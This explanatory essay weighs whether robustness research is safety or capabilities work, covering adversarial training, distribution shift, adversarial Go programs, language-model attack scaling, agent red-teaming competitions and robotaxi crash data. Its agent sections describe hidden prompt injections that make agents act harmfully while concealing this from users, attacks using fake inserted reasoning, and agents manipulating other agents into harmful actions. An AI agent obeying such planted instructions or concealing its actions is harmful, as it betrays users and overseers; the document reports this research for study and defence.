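People can also write examples that fool a language model and add them to its training data. Suppose a model answers questions by finding a sentence with matching words. If someone writes a question whose matching words lead to the wrong sentence, the model has to learn to read more carefully to answer it correctly. This helps explain why Hendrycks found that such examples seem to improve general capabilities, while automated attacks on text don't improve them much.

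Redwood's contractors also wrote adversarial examples, but the team used them to train a filter, so the language model that generated the stories was not trained on them. The side effects of adversarial data depend on which model is trained on it and what the examples teach. The failures of Redwood's filter showed that such data does not guarantee resistance to strong attacks.

### Do leading developers use these methods?

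Developers of the leading language models of 2025 and 2026 publish few details of their training, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they use AdvProp, FreeLB, SAM or NEFTune. The extra computation is one reason to doubt that they use the first three throughout training. SAM roughly doubles the computation needed, and attacks with several steps add more. Researchers are still working on SAM, as *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) shows, but that is little evidence of what companies do.

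NEFTune takes almost no extra compute, so a company could easily adopt it. It may help less when a company has a large, varied set of instructions, because it seems to work by keeping models from copying a small set too closely. Human-written adversarial data fits best with what developers already do, since red-teaming produces examples of failures they can train on.

### Applying Hendrycks's test

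The cases differ in how closely they are related to robustness research and in what kind of robustness they demonstrate.

| Method | Relation to robustness research | Robustness demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from robust models | Robustness research that later helped performance | Resistance to attacks before adaptation |
| AdvProp | Borrowed adversarial training to raise accuracy | Damaged and unusual photographs |
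| FreeLB | Borrowed adversarial training to raise accuracy | Small changes to embeddings |
| NEFTune | Borrowed a rule for scaling noise | None |
| SAM | Similar mathematics, separate origin | Wrong training labels |
| Domain randomisation | Adds data to improve both | Changed physical conditions |
| Human-written adversarial text | Adds data to improve both | Mistakes similar to those in the data |

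The test in *X-Risk Analysis* compares a method's gain in safety with its gain in general capabilities. AdvProp improved both, so the test depends on whether robustness rose by more than the higher accuracy would normally bring. Xie and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Without AdvProp, EfficientNet-B7 was 0.8 points more accurate than the smaller B5 on ImageNet and 8.3 points more accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. Adding AdvProp raised B7's accuracy by a further 0.7 and 7.0 points, which is about the same ratio. On the difficult photographs, AdvProp helped little more than one would expect from a generally better model.

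AdvProp did better on images with blur, noise and other damage. An error score for these images fell by 2.9 points between B5 and B7, but by 6.5 points when Xie and colleagues added AdvProp to B7. The same method can therefore fail the test on one measure of robustness and pass it on another. The ratios are approximate because the comparison uses only two networks.

FreeLB and NEFTune would be hard to justify as safety research under this test, because they improved performance but were not shown to help models resist realistic attacks. Human-written adversarial data would often fail too if it made the whole model more capable. Domain randomisation is harder to classify, because a robot can become much better at its job without gaining what Hendrycks counts as general capabilities.

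Most defences for image models don't improve general capabilities such as clean accuracy, and Hendrycks judged in 2022 that this was true of nearly all of them. The methods described here are well known because they did improve performance, so they can't be used to estimate how common such improvements are across the field. A reasonable guess is that only a small minority of defences against image attacks improve performance, and that such improvements are more common in work on distribution shift and language data.

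In 2019, adversarial training was close to being the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, at which point Hendrycks thinks safety researchers should move on. With AdvProp, a larger EfficientNet reached 85.5%, a record for a model trained without extra data, and beat a model trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. But by the following year, the model that Foret and colleagues used as a starting point had reached 88.2% with the help of many unlabelled images. Someone who followed Hendrycks's rule strictly might therefore have left the field and returned about a year later.

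Applying the test to individual projects makes more sense. Developers who want accuracy can choose whichever attack strength improves it most, which for small networks trained with AdvProp was the weakest one tested. Developers who want security have to train against the attacks they expect, even if accuracy falls. A funder could therefore support security projects without funding accuracy projects, although both use adversarial training.

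## Whether more capable models become more robust

If models became robust simply by becoming more capable, separate safety work on robustness would add little. Companies already spend heavily on capabilities, so a funder could leave robustness to them and pay for work on problems that ordinary progress doesn't solve. *Safetywashing* recommends this for any safety property that reliably improves with scale.

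In measurements so far, whether more capable models become more robust depends on the kind of robustness. People have also argued about the question from intuition. Optimists say that a system isn't really superintelligent if a few altered pixels can fool it, so the problem should disappear as AI improves. Pessimists reply that attackers will become more capable too, and that people still fall for optical illusions. *Safetywashing* calls both arguments dubious and asks for measurements instead, and researchers have since made many.

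### Natural changes in the data

Suppose one image model labels 80% of ordinary photographs correctly and 75% of photographs from a new source. Another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is better on both sets, but it loses 14 points on the new photographs while the first loses only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used this example to separate robustness from accuracy. They defined a model's effective robustness as

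ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary data, acc₂ is accuracy on shifted data, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. They estimated β by fitting a line to models trained without any special robustness method. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, meaning it handles the shift only as well as its ordinary accuracy predicts. With this measure, one can calculate whether safety improved by more than it would have by default, which is the *X-Risk Analysis* test.

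A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both standard and shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, which is how much the method changes accuracy on shifted data. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

They tested 204 ImageNet models. One of the shifted datasets was ImageNetV2, which Taori's co-author Benjamin Recht and others had collected earlier by closely following the procedure used for the original test set. People do about equally well on both sets. The models did worse on ImageNetV2, but their accuracy on the original set predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). On three other datasets, r² was between 0.83 and 0.95.

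Most methods designed to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on these natural shifts. The main exception was training on far more data, which typically added only 1 or 2 percentage points on ImageNetV2. One model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data had slightly negative effective robustness. Resistance to small adversarial changes in pixels was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of −0.05.

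Adversarial training had mixed effects on other tests. One test scored each model on its worst frame from a short stretch of video. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the adversarially trained versions of one common network were still 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the ordinary version. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the line and gained 5.7 points of accuracy.

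Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models. They rescaled accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, and found that many datasets closely followed

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = a + bΦ⁻¹(acc₁)

The fit had an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Longer training and more data of the same kind moved models along the line but not above it. Suppose a = −0.4 and b = 1. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy would then score 81% on shifted data, and one with 99% would score 97%. The gap would shrink from 9 points to 2 without anyone working on robustness.

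This is good evidence for Critch's view that ordinary commercial progress will solve much of the problem of out-of-distribution robustness. Miller and colleagues add that raising accuracy on ordinary data may not be the only or best way to improve accuracy on shifted data.

This linear relationship also fails in some cases. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Models that were all 95% accurate on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one, so their ordinary accuracy would be almost no help to a hospital choosing between them. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary accuracy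 do worse after the shift.

### How *Safetywashing* compared safety with capabilities

*Safetywashing* asked the same question about a much wider range of safety tests. For language models, the researchers did the following:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general abilities, such as school mathematics and medical knowledge, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread.
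2. They found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. If B is the table of rescaled scores and v the list of weights, the models' capabilities scores are Bv. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
3. They scored the same models on a safety test, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
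4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities and safety scores.

A Spearman correlation compares rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, and n models have no ties, it is

1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1))

The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For image models, the researchers used ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score and compared 63 adversarially trained models. They called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

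| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capabilities | Below 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions written to fool earlier language models | 81.5% | No |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, rewording and distractions | 65.5% | No |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar changes from stronger attacks | 45.8% | No |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 templates that people wrote | −31.4% | Yes |
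| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% | Yes |
| GCG | Computed strings of text added to a request | −28.4% | Yes |
| ImageNet-A | Difficult but unaltered photographs | 97.9% | No |
| PGD | Small computed changes to pixels | −41.8% | Yes |

The high correlations are probably due more to how the tests were made than to how models handle attackers. Ordinary GLUE questions had a correlation of 61.7%, so altering them for AdvGLUE barely changed what the test measured. Questions chosen because one generation of models gets them wrong may be merely difficult for later models. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that an older model, ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it, while better models gained at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet.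 They describe a similar case in language, where the best model scored 59% on a test when it was released and a new model scored 86% two months later.

The negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to be less robust. Two of them are stronger than −40%, so a "low" correlation here doesn't mean there was no relationship. But with 26 independent models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one for human jailbreaks about one time in eight. The PGD result is less likely to be chance, but it may reflect the trade-off in adversarial training, since models trained harder against attacks usually lose more ImageNet accuracy.

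The jailbreaks were also transfer attacks, which people had developed elsewhere and the researchers then tried on each model. Attacks adapted to each model might have produced a different ranking.

### What a correlation between models can't show

None of these figures shows what robustness research achieves, because comparing released models mixes several effects together. If the company with the most capable models also spends the most on resisting jailbreaks, its models will do well on both measures, even if capability does nothing for robustness. Conversely, a more capable model may be better at following instructions, including an attacker's, which could cancel the benefit of better safety training.

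Research on a property can also be useful when the correlation is high. If a new method raised every model's robustness score by 20 points, their ranking wouldn't change, so the Spearman correlation would stay the same. To detect the improvement, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without the method. *Safetywashing* mentions requiring this comparison but argues that people tend to drop such rules once a test becomes popular, because it is easier to raise scores with a more capable model.

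A low correlation with capabilities can also mislead, because it doesn't show that research to improve a benchmark's scores is worth funding. Randomly assigned scores would have no correlation with capabilities either.

Correlations can also change as developers adopt new training methods. *Safetywashing* suggests that if a widely used defence made robustness rise with capabilities, researchers could move to other problems. That seems reasonable, but the new correlation would exist only because someone had developed the defence, so it wouldn't show that the research had been unnecessary.

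### Superhuman Go programs

Programs that play Go far better than any person can still be exploited, which suggests that competence alone does not make a system robust. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacker. It steered the game into positions where KataGo failed to protect a large ring of its own stones. Even when KataGo looked ahead through 10 million positions before each move, it lost 72% of games.

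KataGo's developers hadn't prepared it for this attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore tested three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case, because an attacker can make only legal moves and there is no basic conflict between playing well and resisting attack. The defended programs coped well with the original attack, but attackers trained specifically against them found new ways to win:

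| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | Another ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more examples (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
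| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The remaining defence used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of neural network. The resulting program also lost to ring attacks, so the type of network wasn't the cause of the vulnerability.

The defences helped somewhat, since the attackers won less often when the defended programs searched deeply. But the programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which people can easily teach a novice. This is the clearest evidence that a system can be far better than people at a task and still fail in ways that people wouldn't. The evidence is from one game, though, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that training the programs by having them play against themselves causes the weakness. Language models mostly learn in other ways.

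### Bigger language models and more computing power

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested language models with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters, mainly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Their attacks added a short string to the text. Without safety training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the main attack nearly always fooled the smallest model, but fooled one with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. On the spam task, however, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

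Size helped more consistently when safety-trained chat models had to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each training example. In their own adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, though each round took more computation. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%.

Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or rose during this training. That suggests the loss of clean accuracy seen in image models may be avoidable in language models, at least for simple classification.

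The models had trained on attack strings at the end of the text, and they were less robust to unfamiliar attacks. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared nine-tenths of the way through, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

Attackers gained more than defenders from extra computing power. Let D be the computation a developer spends on adversarial training, and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Over the range studied, the relationship was roughly

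A ∝ Dˢ, with s less than 1

If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much compute on defence would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The attacker's compute grew by a smaller factor than the developer's at every model size, but larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues say that if this trend with size continued, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending. Their models were much smaller than today's leading ones, so this is a long extrapolation.

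### AI agents under attack

The AI security company Gray Swan AI ran two public competitions in which participants attacked leading AI agents, with support from the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, and a later study describes the second. In the first, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. When the researchers reused a selection of the successful attacks, most models broke nearly all of the rules under test within 10 to 100 tries.

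More capable models were somewhat harder to attack on average, with many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but quite different robustness.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, in which attackers hid instructions in emails, web pages or code that an agent would read. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

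The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3). A negative correlation here means that more capable models tended to be harder to attack, whereas in *Safetywashing* it meant that they tended to be less safe. But 13 models are too few to settle the question. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability might help a lot or hurt slightly.

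The differences between companies were clearer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the rate fell from 1.3% for the smallest model to 1.0% and 0.5% for the larger ones. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more from each example in defensive training.

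Newer models have also done better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But nobody had designed these attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% may understate its vulnerability. Fable 5 also resisted prompt injection much better than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic works specifically on resisting these attacks, though, so the improvement doesn't show how much greater capability alone would have helped.

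### When more capable agents did worse

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, found that the more capable models they tested were less robust. They built teams of AI agents for jobs such as planning trips and writing software, then told one agent to manipulate the others into a harmful action. At least one attack succeeded for 67.6% of the harmful actions with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, and for 81.7% with the 70-billion-parameter version. The figure was 62.4% for GPT-4o mini and 75.5% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

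The attacking agent used the same model as its targets, so a more capable team also faced a more capable attacker. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama model was also more vulnerable when the researchers added a fixed instruction to the user's request instead of using the agent. The instruction succeeded 64.1% of the time against the larger model and 52.0% against the smaller one. The larger model may have been better at carrying out the harmful instruction.

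Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, was a partial exception. It had the lowest overall failure rate, 40.1%, but failed 94.6% of the time on the travel planning task.

### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more computation when a model answers, for example by having it reason for longer. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI study by Zaremba and others as suggesting that this can reliably improve robustness. Results from the agent competitions are less encouraging. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning did almost nothing for o3-mini. In the 2026 reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

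Attackers can also imitate a model's reasoning. The most successful strategy in the 2026 competition was to insert fake reasoning that made the harmful action seem justified, although most of the models had reasoning turned off, so the strategy may work less well when it is on. In Go, searching more positions helped KataGo but didn't reliably protect it from attacks. More computation seems to help most when a model uses it to look for the relevant threat.

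### Why attackers make a difference

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate failures that occur by chance from failures that someone searches for. Better training may make mistakes far rarer for ordinary users, including under natural shifts, but it can still do little against a persistent attacker, who can find a remaining mistake with enough tries.

Fixed sets of adversarial examples behave more like natural shifts, because the examples stay the same while models improve. Progress on them is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps looking for weaknesses.

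Capability seems to affect robustness to prompt injection and jailbreaks mainly through how developers use it. A larger model can learn more from defensive training, but it may also carry out an attacker's instructions more competently if that training fails. To separate the two effects, researchers could give models of several sizes the same defensive training and then have equally skilled attackers adapt to each one. Howe and colleagues came closest to running this experiment, but they used small models and automated attacks.

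The case for separate safety work is therefore weakest for natural shifts where accuracy already predicts performance, and much stronger for adaptive attacks. It is also reasonable for shifts such as moving a model from one hospital to another, where two equally accurate models can behave very differently and only testing them in the new setting shows which one works.

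## Self-driving cars and the long tail of rare situations

Driving is a good test of whether work on rare situations is safety engineering or product development, because companies have done this work for years and regulators collect crash reports. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Getting the car to recognise the child makes it safer and also brings the company closer to its goal of selling driverless rides.

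### Why rare situations come to dominate

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each once every 100 million miles. The second can meet 100,000 kinds, each once every 100 billion miles. Engineers drive each car for a billion miles and fix every surprise they see.

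The first car encounters each of its possible surprises about ten times, so with luck the engineers fix them all. The second encounters only about 1% of its possible surprises, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises to only 1.01 million miles, barely more than before.

More generally, let λᵢ be the rate per mile at which surprise i turns up. The chance that engineers haven't seen it after T miles is e^(−λᵢT), so the rate of surprises that remains is

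Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢT)

Suppose a car faces both of Koopman's lists and so starts with two surprises per million miles, half of them from the rare list. A billion miles of testing roughly halves that rate because engineers can find the common surprises, and nearly all the surprises that remain come from the rare list. Another billion miles would lower the rate by only about 1% more. The tail here is in how often situations occur, whereas the tail in the earlier Pareto example was in how much harm each event does.

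Koopman concluded in the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make it impossible to rely on a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. His example assumes that each fix helps with only one kind of surprise. Progress would be faster if teaching a car about overturned lorries also helped it with overturned buses, and he agrees that engineers should try to make fixes generalise like this. He also put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" when he applied the idea to real roads.

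### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much test driving a self-driving car would need. Call this rate r. If the car were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that it would cover n miles without a death would be

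(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as people, we need this chance to be no more than 5%. Therefore

n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

It takes even longer to show that a car is slightly safer than people. If its true death rate is r₁, and the number of deaths turns out as expected, the distance needed for 95% confidence is roughly

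n ≈ 1.645² · r₁/(r − r₁)²

For a car that is 20% safer, this comes to about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before release can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries on its own.

The website Driverless Future called their conclusion untenable and objected to the statistical argument behind it. One assumption it describes, a constant failure rate, is doubtful for cars whose software keeps changing. An update may make the car safer or introduce a new fault, so miles driven with old software are weaker evidence about the current version.

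Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has a lower rate. But a car could avoid many minor injuries and still fail in the unusual situations that cause deaths.

### What companies do about rare situations

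Companies search recordings from their own fleets for unusual scenes, such as one where the car braked suddenly or a cyclist moved in a way the software hadn't predicted. Engineers look for similar recordings, label what happened, train a new version of the software on them and replay the scenes to check whether it does better. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a system that uses semantic reasoning and generative AI to identify rare failures and turn them into training material, though this is the company's own account.

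Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. Under most combinations of speed and distance nothing happens, so nearly all random tests are wasted. Suppose sudden braking causes a crash in one of every million ordinary situations. If engineers simulate sudden braking 10,000 times more often than it really occurs, they will see a crash about once in 100 tests, and can divide by 10,000 to estimate the real rate. The estimate is only as good as the simulation and their knowledge of how often drivers really brake suddenly.

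Outsiders can use these methods too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. It had only 6 of 14 basic driving competencies and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed unsafe situations that nobody had known about.

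Other methods limit the harm from situations the car can't handle. The car may slow down, stop or pull over, which engineers call a fallback manoeuvre. It may request a remote worker's help with a confusing scene. The company can also restrict it to places and weather it handles well. Waymo's cities have had little snow, for instance, and Tesla's robotaxis mainly use low-speed routes.

These precautions look more like pure safety work than data mining does, because asking for help doesn't make a car better at driving. But they also let companies release cars earlier, since a company can launch in Phoenix before its cars can drive in snow. Waymo credits remote assistance with helping it expand safely.

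The latest approach uses models that reason in words about what they see. A model might work out that a ball rolling into the road means a child could follow, even if it was trained on few examples of that scene. In January 2026, Nvidia released Alpamayo, an open model of this kind intended for rare situations. Such models could help with Koopman's second list, because one piece of general knowledge can cover many kinds of surprise. There is still little public evidence that they reduce crashes. Waymo's published rates combine all its software versions, so they can't show what any particular method contributed.

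### Failures in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the classification changed. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

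People often cross roads in the wrong place, so this failure didn't involve a rare situation. The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision. Uber suspended its tests, later resumed them with two employees in each car, and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

The San Francisco crash in October 2023 did involve a rare situation. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, which is a standard precaution, and dragged her about 20 feet.

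Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a crash. California suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise hadn't been open with officials about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

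In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis failed in a more ordinary situation, driving past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes, some of them after Waymo had already updated its software. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December. School buses are too common to count as an edge case, as Tech Brew (2026) points out, so a company can evidently work on rare situations for years and still handle a common one badly.

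Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. According to Waymo, its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm, and a surge in these requests caused delays. The company suspended service and then updated its software to use information about power cuts.

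One dark traffic light isn't very unusual, but hundreds failed together, and this rare event overwhelmed a precaution that worked well for one car at a time. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes a minute. If the requests were evenly spread, about 17 workers could keep up. If every car asks once every five minutes, the company needs 200. Koopman (2026) argues that remote assistants do have a safety role, because their answers affect what the car does.

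### How often the cars crash

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
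| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crash numbers but treat the human rates as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. The human injury figure, for example, includes an adjustment for unreported crashes.

Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that doesn't show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Their calculation requires a record with no deaths, and it uses a national rate that includes motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

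Waymo's method has passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied it to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. They did this work for Waymo, so independent research is important.

Teoh and colleagues read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% if the only uncertainty is chance variation in the 64 crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)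 reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The Teoh study hasn't yet completed peer review, and it relies on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count.

Empty cars complicate injury comparisons. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless cars in crashes had no passengers, which accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injured someone. However, airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the benefit.

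These comparisons also include all human drivers, even drunk and distracted ones. A comparison with all drivers is the right way to test whether replacing them would reduce crashes, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.

### Tesla's service

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars and began removing them in January 2026. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September. By mid-November, Tesla had registered 1,507 driverless vehicles in Texas, compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though registered cars aren't necessarily carrying passengers. On 19 November, Tesla began offering rides in Dallas in the Cybercab,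 which has no steering wheel or pedals. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars still have human drivers. Tesla expects to let owners add their own cars to its network in limited areas from the second quarter of 2027.

Tesla's safety evidence is much thinner than Waymo's. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* reports an estimate of 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to January 2026, about four times the rate Tesla gives for minor crashes by average drivers. But robotaxi companies have had to report bumps that most drivers would ignore, so the two rates aren't really comparable.

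In July, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident, Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. At the crash rate that Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, they would average only 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and have a 29% chance of having none. The claim is therefore weak evidence of safety even if "notable" includes every injury. In November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), used federal reports to argue that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were rising faster than its robotaxi mileage. Tesla has withheld its crash descriptions from the public reports, so outsiders can't easily check either account.

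### Safer cars, earlier cars or both?

Reliability clearly led to earlier release. A robotaxi that needs a driver saves the company little money, and long-tail work lets the company remove the driver. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) links Tesla's move to round-the-clock service in November to a software upgrade. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* reports that Waymo, by contrast, stopped operating in that city for five months after cars got stuck on flooded roads.

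It is harder to tell whether reliability also raised the standard at release, as it would in Christiano's model but not in Critch's. An earlier study that Jang cites found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million miles. The figure is now 82%, after about 38 times as many miles. Waymo seems to have used its progress mostly to drive in more places at a similar level of safety, which is roughly what Critch would predict. But the human benchmarks changed between the studies, and keeping the same record on harder streets would require better driving.

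A comparison between companies would be more informative, but Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies hadn't published enough mileage data. Their data therefore don't show whether Cruise released its cars at a lower standard.

Even if the standard stayed the same, earlier release improved safety wherever the cars were already safer than the drivers they replaced. By Waymo's figures, its cars have avoided about 841 injury crashes, all since their release. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that widespread use would help the cars learn faster. More driving could offset some of the gain, but with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, more than five robotaxi miles would have to replace each mile of human driving to cancel it out.

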